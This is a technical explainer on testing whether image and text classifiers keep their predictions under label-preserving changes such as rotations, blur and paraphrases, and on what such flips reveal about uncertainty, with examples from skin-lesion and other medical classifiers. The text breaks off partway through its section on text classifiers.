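# Testing a classifier's stability with label-preserving changes to its input, and what disagreement says about its uncertainty

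## What the test does and what its result could mean

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose a clinic uses one to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. A nurse uploads a photograph and the classifier returns "benign". She rotates the picture by two degrees, uploads it again, and the classifier returns "malignant". The lesion hasn't changed, so one of the two answers must be wrong. The test shows the classifier several altered versions of one input, each altered so that the correct answer stays the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. It doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a clinic can run it on a new patient's photograph when classifying it.

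The example of the nurse and her photograph is invented, but real classifiers do behave this way. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from ordinary moles. They then rotated and mirrored the test photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes produced wrong answers for 6.5 to 22% of the lesions, depending on the test set, although the same kinds of change had been used throughout training. Some predictions also changed when a lesion was photographed again in the same session. In one set of teledermatology images, this happened for 24 of the 79 lesions with repeated photographs (30%).

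In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how often rotating a picture by exactly two degrees changed the label given by four common image networks. The label changed for 9.8% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, for 5.2% of photographs of outdoor scenes, and for none of a set of retinal scans. The scans were 28 pixels across, so a two-degree turn shifted no pixel far enough to land in its neighbour's place, and the rotated scan was identical to the original.

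### From scores to a flip

The last step of a classifier's computation gives each class a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. In a made-up example, the nurse's photograph gets logits of 1.2 for benign and 0.8 for malignant, which become probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so the label is benign. The gap between the two highest logits, here 0.4, is the margin. After the rotation, the logits are 0.9 and 1.1, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, and the label is malignant. Each logit moved by only 0.3, but this changed the label because the margin was small.

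The rotation is a label-preserving transformation, a change to an input that leaves its correct label the same. For a sentence, a paraphrase can do the same job. Each transformed version, as shown to the classifier, is a view. The strength of a transformation is how far it changes the input, and its parameter sets it: degrees of rotation, noise level, amount of rewording. A flip is a view on which the predicted label differs from the prediction on the unaltered input. Label stability is the share of views that keep the original label. For $K$ transformations $T_1, \dots, T_K$ and predicted label $\hat y$,

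$$S(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(T_k(x))=\hat y(x)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. If eight of ten rotated copies stay benign, label stability is 0.8 and the flip rate is 0.2.

Published percentages do not all follow this formula. The 9.8% that Kalita and Singh found is a rate for a single view. Young and colleagues counted a lesion as inconsistent if any one of many transformations changed its classification, so adding views can raise that share but never lower it. They also used an unusual classification threshold. On the teledermatology images, their main network flagged melanoma at any probability above 20.9%, the point at which its sensitivity matched that of dermatologists, and a flip meant crossing that threshold. The median change in melanoma probability across three test sets was only 0.014, but 16 of the 101 teledermatology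 lesions crossed the threshold.

### Confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's standard confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability it gives its top class on the unaltered input. A low MSP already serves as a warning, and it needs no extra views. In the nurse's case, the MSP is 0.60.

Researchers judge a confidence score by its calibration and its ranking. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Studies define positive cases differently. Young and colleagues ranked melanomas against moles, while Kalita and Singh ranked correct predictions against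 incorrect ones, so the same AUROC would mean different things in the two papers. A score can also rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. The main melanoma network ranked the teledermatology lesions about as well as dermatologists did, but its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7% when its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Suitable training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a fair coin, whose next toss nobody can predict even after studying many earlier ones. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" is equally unsure, but could look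 the word up in a dictionary. In the clinic, a photograph too blurred to show the lesion's border leaves aleatoric uncertainty, and a kind of lesion absent from the training pictures leaves epistemic uncertainty. Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that an additional measurement can separate classes that overlapped without it, and a biopsy would do this for the blurred photograph.

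The word "suitable" in the definition matters because extra data does not always reduce uncertainty. Robin Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case in which every training example comes from one region of inputs. A hidden fact determines the labels in a neighbouring region, and the training examples contain no information about that fact. A single labelled example from the neighbouring region removes the uncertainty there, but more examples from the first region never reduce it. Similarly, a thousand more photographs of arms might not reduce a classifier's uncertainty about lesions under fingernails.

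### Three questions behind one number

When the label changes, the nurse may want to know whether this prediction is correct, whether the model has learned about inputs like this one, and whether it reacts to changes that should not matter. The flip rate directly measures only the third, though people often expect it to answer all three. A flip is an instance of input sensitivity, the tendency of a fixed model's output to change when its input is altered, whatever the cause. Any conclusion about correctness, or about what the model has learned, is an inference from that sensitivity.

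That inference can fail in either direction. A program that returns "benign" for every picture has a perfect label stability of 1 on every lesion and is right about all the benign ones, yet it has learned nothing about skin. Conversely, a classifier with unlimited training data may be given a photograph that fits both diagnoses equally well. The best probabilities it can give are close to 0.5 each, so a trivial change may flip the label even though there is nothing left to learn.

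One network in Kalita and Singh's study of retinal scans came close to the constant program, which gives every input the same label. Scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. Over the whole test set, it was right 63% of the time, while 91% of the views kept their label, including the one in six whose rotation left the scan unchanged.

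Confidence can also fail to reveal a gap in what a model has learned. Young and colleagues showed pictures of two other skin conditions, actinic and seborrheic keratosis, to a network trained only on melanomas and moles. Its confidence on these pictures did not differ detectably from its confidence on melanomas. A softmax classifier has to spread its probability over the classes it knows. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs. If it is shown a bird, it will very likely not split its probability evenly, because the bird's features will fit one class better than the other.

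Label stability is a coarse measure even of sensitivity, because it cannot distinguish a network whose internal representations barely move from one whose representations move without reaching a class boundary. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares large networks pretrained on tissue slides with general-purpose ones, using quarter-turn rotations and mirror images. The tissue networks kept their label in 97% of the views. Their representations moved as far as those of the general-purpose networks, but larger margins kept them from reaching a class boundary. A differently built network was stable because its representations hardly moved.

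Crossing stability with correctness gives four cases. Young and colleagues sorted their lesions into these same groups; the examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Original prediction right | Original prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable: every view keeps the label** | A mole that the classifier labels benign at every angle | A melanoma that it labels benign at every angle |
| **Unstable: at least one view flips** | A melanoma that it recognises upright and misses after a rotation | A melanoma that it misses upright and recognises after a rotation |

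Correct predictions tend to be more stable than wrong ones, but there are many exceptions. The dangerous cell is the upper right, where the classifier is wrong and the test gives no warning. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar table for eight types of skin lesion, with "certain" and "uncertain" in place of stable and unstable. The counts depend on the threshold for "uncertain", and one aim in setting it is to leave as few errors as possible labelled "certain". With more than two classes, the lower right cell is also less reassuring, because the prediction may change from one wrong label to another.

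### Averaging the views and measuring their disagreement

Test-time augmentation (TTA) means running a trained model on several views of one input. Two different procedures share the name. In averaging, the mean of the predictions replaces the original answer:

$$\bar p(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y \mid T_k(x)).$$

In measuring disagreement, the original answer stands, and the user attaches a number for how much the predictions differ from view to view.

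Different sets of views can have the same average. Suppose every view of photograph A gives benign a probability of 0.60, while half the views of photograph B give it 0.95 and the other half 0.25. Both average 0.60, but the standard deviation across views is 0 for A and 0.35 for B, and the classifier labels half of B's views malignant. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) presents the average alongside the variance for segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel of an image. In segmentation, the user has to turn each output back to the original orientation before comparing pixels, which is unnecessary when the whole image gets a single label.

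Test-time augmentation (TTA) was first used to improve accuracy by averaging predictions over altered versions of an input. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) traces this practice to papers such as the one on AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition. AlexNet's designers cut five patches from each test image, mirrored them, and averaged the predictions over all ten. In 2018, Ayhan and Berens used the spread of predictions across altered photographs of the retina to measure uncertainty. By 2021, Gawlikowski and colleagues counted TTA among four general types of uncertainty method for neural networks, though researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the spread reflects.

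Results on averaging are also evidence about the lower row of the table. If every view keeps the original label, that class has the highest score in every view and therefore in the average. So when averaging changes a label, at least one view must have flipped. Shanmugam and colleagues averaged predictions over 30 crops, mirror images and enlargements on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Overall accuracy rose, so many of the unstable predictions had been wrong. But with one widely used network, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong after the change. Crops often caused these errors. In one case, the correct label was "palace", but the averaged prediction was "dome".

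*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) states that averaging assumes the average prediction over the views will be close to the prediction on the clean input. Measuring disagreement does not require this assumption. The paper reports systematic failures of the assumption in medical image classification. Where it fails, the average may be a poor substitute for the original prediction, but the disagreement still shows that the model's output changed.

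*iStructTab* (2026) tested a skin-lesion classifier on five views of each image, made with rotations of up to 15 degrees, mirroring, mild changes of brightness and contrast, and weak noise. The predicted label changed in at least one view for about 42% of the images. Replacing the original prediction with a majority vote over the views reduced accuracy from 85.17% to 68.95%. The 42% still measures the classifier's sensitivity to changes in its input, but the paper suggests that some of the alterations may have been too strong, and it does not break the result down by type of alteration.

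A classifier's predictions can differ across transformed copies of an image even when averaging them doesn't improve its performance. Young and colleagues found that averaging over transformed copies did not improve their main network's AUROC, although the same network changed its classification of 16 of the 101 teledermatology lesions.

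## Choosing image transformations and limiting their strength

A flip rate means little unless the user knows which transformations produced it. Rotating a photograph by half a degree may cause no flips, while cropping, darkening and blurring it until little of the subject remains may change the prediction on every view. The tester therefore has to choose the transformations and limit the strength of each. For photographs, these are mostly rotations, mirror images, crops, blur, noise, compression and shifts in brightness, contrast or colour. Sentences require paraphrases and different checks.

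### Three limits

At the chosen strength, a transformation must meet three conditions: the correct label stays the same, the altered image is one the system could receive in use, and it is clear whether the model's training included alterations of that kind. A transformation can fail just one of these conditions, and what a change in the predicted label means depends on which one it fails.

A slight blur leaves a melanoma recognisable, but a heavy blur removes the irregular border that a dermatologist looks for. If a classifier labels the sharp photograph malignant and the heavily blurred one benign, both answers may be reasonable, because nobody could identify a melanoma in the blurred one. An unchanged label would be more surprising, because the classifier might be relying on a pen mark next to the lesion.

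Whether a transformation preserves a label depends on what the label records. In *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning*, Bisbal, Winter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to segment brain scans, labelling the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of nine arteries by name. Eight of the nine are left and right versions of the same four vessels, so mirroring a scan would make a right carotid artery look like a left one. At test time, the researchers rotated and shifted the scans but did not mirror them. *PruDensNet*, which classifies brain tumours in MRI scans, does include a mirror image among its views. This is harmless as long as the label names the type of tumour and not its side.

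Transformations of signals can also change the correct label. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, masked a random 10% of each heart recording before giving it to a rhythm classifier. Atrial fibrillation shows up partly as irregular spacing between heartbeats. If the masked samples happened to be adjacent, they could hide a beat and make a regular rhythm look irregular.

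A transformation can also preserve the label but be unrealistic where the classifier is used. A dermatologist would still recognise a melanoma under a strong green tint, but if the clinic never receives green photographs, a changed prediction on one is a false alarm. Software can also add unrealistic details. When Kalita and Singh rotated a picture, their program filled the uncovered corners with black, which a tilted camera would not do, so the corners may have caused some of the changed predictions. Which changes are realistic also depends on the location. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that heavy snow matters less for self-driving cars in the tropics.

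Some transformations are clearly justified by what the image shows. *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* justifies mirroring dental X-rays on the grounds that the two sides of a panoramic view are broadly symmetric, so the mirrored film could have come from another patient. A cell under a microscope has no natural top, so the quarter turns and mirror images in *Domain-Aware and Multi-Scale Deep Learning Framework for Sperm Morphology Classification* produce pictures that a technician might have taken.

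The training limit concerns whether the network has seen a change before. Suppose the clinic installs lamps with a warm light. Dermatologists read the photographs as easily as before, and such photographs now arrive every day, but every training picture was taken under white light. If the warm tint flips the label, it reveals a real weakness in the network. But that weakness may affect half the lesions in the clinic, so the flip doesn't show that this lesion is especially hard to classify. If training did include warm light, it already pushed the network to keep its label under that change. A remaining flip is then stronger evidence about the individual photograph, while stability is weaker evidence because training rewarded it.

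Bisbal and colleagues avoided unfamiliar views by drawing test-time rotations and shifts from the ranges used in training. The table lists their ranges with those of the other medical studies.

| Study | What the model labels | Alterations at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Bisbal and colleagues | Arteries in brain scans, voxel by voxel (segmentation) | Rotations of up to 18 degrees and shifts of up to 5 voxels on each axis |
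| *PruDensNet* | Brain tumours in MRI scans | Mirroring, rotations of 8 degrees either way, a mild change of the brightness curve |
| *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* | Lesions at tooth roots (detection) | A mirrored copy at 0.83 of full size, an unmirrored copy at 0.67 |
| *Domain-Aware and Multi-Scale Deep Learning Framework for Sperm Morphology Classification* | Sperm cells, whole image | Mirroring in two directions, turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a transposed copy |
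| Chen and colleagues | Heart rhythm in a 10-second recording | 10% of the signal masked at random |

The right transformations and strength limits depend on the task. Rotating an image of a cell by 90 degrees is harmless, but rotating a brain scan that far would give it an orientation that the scanner never produces.

### Measuring how much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues used measurements, rather than the designer's guess, to limit the strength of transformations. They studied vision systems that take over human tasks, such as recognising cars on the road. Their principle is that if a change in a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. They therefore test the machine within the range of changes that leaves human decisions intact.

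To choose the transformations, they started with an existing checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. Of 50 transformations from two public software collections, 45 corresponded to a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of strengths. Taking one transformation per hazard left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, artificial frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, random noise, and shifts in the red, green and blue channels.

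The next step was a common scale for strength. A transformation's own parameter is a poor scale because its effect depends on the picture. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, and brightening a pale one can wash it out. Hu and colleagues therefore combined two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when a person could not see the difference between the original $x$ and the altered picture $x'$. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. It is 1 for perfect quality, falls towards 0 as the picture degrades, and exceeds 1 if the change improves it. The visible change is

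$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1,\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Visible change is zero if a transformation is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise, it is the share of fidelity lost. In the paper, two altered versions of one car photograph have visible changes of 0.507 and 0.985.

About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose between "car" and "not car". For each of the eight transformations, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, covering the whole range of visible change. Five people judged every picture, which gave 40,000 answers for altered pictures and 40,000 for originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so memory could not help.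 Showing the originals equally briefly gave a baseline, because people make some mistakes at 200 milliseconds even on unaltered pictures.

To find the tolerated range, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visible change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the threshold $t_c$, at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. A second threshold, $t_p$, marks the point at which people stopped giving the same answer to the altered picture as to the original. As the baseline for $t_p$, they used the agreement on the 5% of pairs with the least visible change rather than perfect agreement, because the two answers came from different people.

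| Transformation | ImageNet: correct answer kept up to ($t_c$) | ImageNet: same answer kept up to ($t_p$) | CIFAR-10: $t_c$ | CIFAR-10: $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
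| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead of the tabulated 0.87.)

Each threshold sets a requirement for the classifier. To preserve correctness, the classifier must be at least as accurate on altered pictures with $\Delta_v \le t_c$ as on the originals. To preserve predictions, it must keep its original label at least as often across all pictures with $\Delta_v \le t_p$ as on barely changed ones. Only the correctness check needs labelled pictures, so a clinic can check predictions before it knows the diagnosis.

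A transformation can preserve correctness without preserving predictions when it corrects about as many answers as it spoils. For contrast on ImageNet, human accuracy held up to a change of 0.77, but people's answers began to differ from those on the original images at 0.28. Hu and colleagues also tested six classifiers with random noise, and the one that ranked first for preserving correctness ranked fifth for preserving predictions.

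None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some missed by very little. The accuracy of ResNet50, a common image network, fell from 99.53% on the originals to 99.08% with noise in the tolerated range. The estimated drop was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the upper end of the confidence interval was about 1.45 points. ResNet50 failed because that upper end had to be zero or lower, although the true drop may be close to zero. Other gaps were much larger. Under contrast changes on CIFAR-10, the worst network kept 88.8% of its labels, while the requirement was 99.1%.

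Hu and colleagues state that their human data apply only to one combination of task, kind of image and transformation. Their JPEG threshold, for example, is 0.94 for ImageNet photographs but 0.60 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Similarly, the 0.98 threshold for defocus blur means that people could still tell whether a picture contained a car after it had lost nearly all its measured fidelity, but a dermatologist shouldn't be expected to grade a lesion's border under that much blur. The thresholds are also averages. A blur that leaves the car recognizable in most photographs may erase a small car in the corner of one, so a flipped prediction within the range can still be reasonable for that picture.

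VIF suits transformations that weaken the image signal or add noise to it, such as blur, compression and altered contrast. It doesn't suit rotations, which move the content, and the eight transformations include no rotations, shifts or crops. The user has to set limits for these by showing people transformed pictures, for example pictures turned by different angles to find a limit in degrees.

For the transformations it covers, the measure can also be used in the clinic, because it needs only the original picture and the altered one. A program can compute $\Delta_v$ for each view and discard any view above the limit before running the classifier. The lower of the two thresholds is the safer limit. This check handles the photograph that was already so pale that a standard increase in brightness ruins it.

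### Why pixel distance is a poor limit

An easier way to limit strength would be to cap the pixel-by-pixel distance between the original and altered pictures. The usual measure is the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Kalita and Singh measured this distance for six mild transformations, along with the flip rates of four networks. They altered each picture at its original size and measured the distance after enlarging it to the 224 pixels the networks expect.

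| Transformation and setting | CIFAR-10: flips (distance) | Outdoor scenes: flips (distance) | Retinal scans: flips (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 21.7% (9.3) | 3.2% (7.5) | 2.3% (0.6) |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 9.8% (15.2) | 5.2% (50.9) | 0.0% (0.0) |
| Blur over 3 × 3 pixels, standard deviation 0.5 | 9.1% (5.5) | 2.5% (7.6) | 14.9% (6.1) |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 6.1% (2.6) | 2.0% (2.6) | 21.9% (2.6) |
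| Brightness raised by 10% | 2.8% (19.1) | 1.2% (18.1) | 3.7% (8.3) |
| Contrast raised by 10% | 2.5% (7.6) | 1.1% (8.0) | 3.6% (5.4) |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression produced about half the distance that the brightness increase did (9.3 against 19.1), but it flipped 21.7% of the predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. On the retinal scans, noise produced a smaller distance than brightness, contrast or blur, but flipped more predictions than any of them. The same setting can also change different images by very different amounts. Two degrees of rotation produced a distance of 50.9 on the outdoor scenes and 0 on the 28-pixel retinal scans.

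Distance is a bad limit because it fails to protect the correct label. A high flip rate at a short distance wouldn't be enough to show this, since the limit isn't meant to predict flips. On CIFAR-10, allowing only distances below 10 would admit JPEG compression but rule out the two-degree rotation and the 10% increase in brightness, neither of which would stop anyone recognising a cat. Squared differences ignore what the pixels show. A uniform increase in brightness changes almost every pixel but hardly affects the shapes, while repainting a few pixels can close the loop of a handwritten 6. Hu and colleagues rejected mean squared error, which is closely related to this distance, because it doesn't adequately reflect the change that people see.

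Kalita and Singh also checked whether the transformations preserved the labels. A vision-language model judged 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones without seeing the original labels, and it assigned the original class to all 420. This is reassuring for six mild changes, but it is a screening check that no human confirmed. The 360 images included only 20 for each combination of transformation and dataset. Even if the model made no mistakes, finding no lost labels among 20 images is compatible with a true rate of label loss of up to about 14%. The check did not cover retinal scans, which would have required a specialist's judgment.

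The choice of transformations also affects which networks look stable. Kalita and Singh ranked their networks using all six transformations, then compared that ranking with the rankings from smaller sets. The average agreement was 0.44 for a single transformation, 0.68 for three and 0.88 for five, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A user who tests only rotation may well prefer a different network from one who tests only compression.

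### What excessive or unfamiliar changes do

Label stability can distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones only at intermediate strengths, because every prediction is stable at zero strength and nearly all may flip at extreme strength. To find a useful strength, Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using their six transformations at five levels, starting from the settings in the table. They gave each picture a consistency score, which averages label stability with a measure of how little the confidence changed, and checked how well the score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. The score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at level 1 to 0.755 at level 5. MSP, which uses no altered views, had an AUROC of 0.920 throughout.

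Selecting the level on a separate set of pictures gave level 1 in 40 of 42 runs. Level 1 was the mildest option, so the best strength may be milder still. The preprint doesn't give the settings for levels 2 to 5, so it is hard to tell whether the stronger changes invalidated the labels or only produced pictures unlike those the networks were trained on.

An unsuitable set of views can greatly reduce accuracy. In *iStructTab*, a majority vote over five altered views lowered the skin-lesion classifier's accuracy from 85.17% to 68.95%. The classifier also receives patient data such as age. When *iStructTab* replaced every photograph with a blurred average of many photographs, leaving the patient data as the only useful input, accuracy was 66.40%. Voting over the altered photographs was therefore only 2.55 percentage points more accurate than relying on the patient data alone.

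Those flips would also have been a poor warning of errors. A clinic that sent every unstable case to a dermatologist would have sent mostly cases that the classifier had originally got right. The classifier was originally wrong on 14.83% of the images, while the label changed in at least one view for 42.04%. Even if every error had been among the images whose label changed, about 65% of those images would still have had a correct original prediction.

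It isn't certain which limit the views exceeded. Small rotations and mirroring seem unlikely to change what a lesion is. *iStructTab* suggests using weaker alterations or training the model to ignore them, and these remedies address different causes. In another test, image noise with a total size of 0.01 hardly changed the same classifier's logits, so a user who had tried only that noise would have concluded that the classifier was insensitive to changes in the photograph.

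The gap between training and testing is easier to identify in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, which trained four kinds of model on unaltered 28-pixel images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. It then averaged their predictions over 50 views of each image, altered by mirroring, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest network's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4% on bowel tissue, and the only gain was 1.6 percentage points, for the same network on skin lesions.

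Mirroring doesn't change which tissue a picture shows, so lost labels can't explain the whole drop. The large tissue networks in the histology study described earlier kept their predicted label in 97% of views under mirroring and quarter turns. But those changes move pixels without blending them, while a 15-degree turn of a 28-pixel image alters a large share of the pixel values. The turn may have removed some of the fine texture that identifies a tissue, and in those pictures the original label may no longer apply.

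*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* attributes most of the damage to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. If altered images shift those signals, the recorded averages no longer fit. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With ten altered views plus the original, recomputing the averages on altered images cut the largest network's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3, but it made results on tissue worse. Two simpler models without batch normalisation also lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells with 50 views. The study is a single-author preprint, and its abstract and results are inconsistent about whether adding views increases the loss or partly reverses it. The safer conclusion is that networks trained only on unaltered images can perform very badly when images are changed in ways that look modest to people.

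Accuracy also depended on the kind of change. The largest network scored 95.7% on unaltered images of blood cells. Over 25 views, its accuracy was 90.1% with changes of brightness, contrast and blur, 88.1% with rotations, crops and mirroring, and 85.4% with both kinds together. Two transformations that each pass a check can do more harm in combination, so the user should also check the combined view.

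Other medical classifiers cope with altered views or benefit from them. In *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, averaging over 16 views raised the F1 score of a group of networks by 0.009, although one member did slightly worse. (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right.) In *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification*, which tested several networks on dental X-rays with five views each, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.9% for one network and fell from 61.9% to 57.5% for another. Both networks had the same task and the same kinds of alteration, so the alterations cannot have destroyed most of the labels, and the second network handled them less well. Settings that suit one model therefore need to be rechecked on the next.

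These results all concern averaging, but a loss of accuracy also matters for disagreement. It means the classifier makes many errors on the views that it didn't make on the original image, and each of those errors adds a flip that has little to do with whether the original answer was right.

### Whether one range suits every class

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, while an 8 remains an 8, so the safe range of rotation differs between these two classes in the same task. Similarly, a colour shift in an image of a skin lesion could be harmless for one diagnosis but might hide the main sign of another that doctors recognise by colour.

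Using the narrowest range that any class requires, or leaving the transformation out, is safer than giving each class its own range. The correct class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the program would have to choose the range by the predicted class, and it would apply the wrong range when the prediction is wrong. For example, a 9 that the classifier mistook for an 8 would get the wider range meant for an 8.

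Checking all classes together can easily miss the class with the narrowest range of label-preserving strengths. Hu and colleagues estimated one threshold for pictures with and without cars together, which suits a question with two answers. In a task with many classes, a pooled threshold mostly reflects the common classes. If a disease makes up 5% of a clinic's photographs, a random sample of 100 contains about five photographs of it, too few to show that a transformation preserves its label. The user has to pick extra pictures from the rare classes.

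### A procedure for setting the ranges

The limits and the evidence suggest an order of work. The example is again the clinic's lesion classifier.

1. **List the changes that happen in practice.** Staff hold the camera at different angles and distances, the lamps differ, some pictures are slightly out of focus, and the upload software compresses them. Each of these suggests a transformation. A general hazard list such as the one Hu and colleagues used can reveal omissions.

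2. **Exclude changes that can alter the label or never occur.** A crop that might cut off the lesion goes, and so does a strong green tint. Mirroring can stay if the label doesn't record which side of the body the lesion is on. For every transformation that remains, write down whether the model's training included it and over what range. If the training records don't say, treat a flip as possible evidence of unfamiliarity.

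3. **Set an upper limit with human judges.** Show dermatologists altered photographs across a range of strengths, with unaltered ones mixed in and no judge seeing two versions of the same lesion. The limit is the strength below which their diagnoses are as accurate and as consistent as on the originals. Repeat the check for each class and for combined transformations. An automatic judge can screen out obvious failures first, but it can't take the place of the specialists.

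4. **Sweep the strength on held-out data.** Run the classifier on labelled photographs that played no part in training, at several strengths from almost nothing up to the human limit. Record the flip rate separately for correct and wrong predictions, for each transformation and each class. Confirm that the altered file really differs from the original, since a rotation that moves no pixel will always appear stable. Choose the strength at which flips best separate wrong predictions from correct ones. If the mildest setting wins, add milder ones and run the sweep again.

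5. **Freeze the settings before the final test.** Fix the transformations, their ranges, the number of views and the rule for drawing random strengths, and then measure the result on photographs that the sweep did not use. Someone who adjusts the strength after seeing the final results can obtain almost any flip rate. A new camera, a different image size or a retrained model calls for a new sweep, and a new kind of image or a new diagnosis also calls for new human judgements.

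## Choosing paraphrases and other changes for text classifiers

A tester can rotate a photograph by two degrees or by four, but there is no comparable measure of how much a sentence has changed. Counting replaced words doesn't work, because replacing ten words may not affect the correct label, while deleting "not" can reverse it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two images with different pixels can look identical to a person, whereas two different sentences can always be told apart. Since every change to a text is visible, somebody has to decide whether it matters for the label. The three limits on image transformations also apply to text.

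Suppose a forum uses a classifier to flag threats, and a user writes: "Post my address again and I will come to your house and hurt you." A paraphrasing program returns three versions:

1. "If you post my address again, I'm coming to your house to hurt you."
2. "Put my address online one more time and I'll turn up at your place and hurt you."
3. "If you share my address again, I may have to come over and talk to you about it."

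The third version is fluent and keeps the address and the visit, but it drops the threat of injury. A classifier that flags the original and the first two versions but passes the third is correct each time, yet its label stability is only two thirds. A lost negation can instead add a threat, as when "I would never hurt you" is paraphrased as "I would hurt you", and this also lowers a correct classifier's stability score.

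Even a small share of bad paraphrases can account for most of the flips. Suppose 5% of paraphrases change the correct label, and a good classifier changes its prediction on 90% of those and 3% of the rest. Out of 1,000 paraphrases, 45 flips come from the bad ones and about 29 from the others. The classifier was therefore right to change its prediction in around 60% of the flips.

### From the safest changes to the riskiest

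Layout changes, such as extra spaces, blank lines and indentation, are the least likely to change the correct label. A program can check them by removing the spacing from both versions and comparing what remains. This check fails where the layout has meaning, and if it also ignores capital letters, it will miss changes to or from all capitals, which may matter for toxicity. Typing errors are slightly riskier. They preserve the meaning as long as a reader can correct them, but a slip that turns "not" into "now" produces a real word, which a spelling checker won't flag.

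Swapping a name preserves the label when the label doesn't depend on the name. "Dr Patel was rude to my mother" is a complaint whoever the doctor is. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) made such swaps familiar through its invariance tests, which check that a classifier's prediction stays the same after an irrelevant edit. A tester can check the swaps against a list of interchangeable names, but the list fails when the name affects the meaning. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests hate-speech classifiers by swapping the group that a sentence mentions. Some groups have reclaimed slurs that members now use among themselves, and other groups have no equivalent, so swapping the group in a sentence that contains a reclaimed slur can change whether the sentence is hateful.

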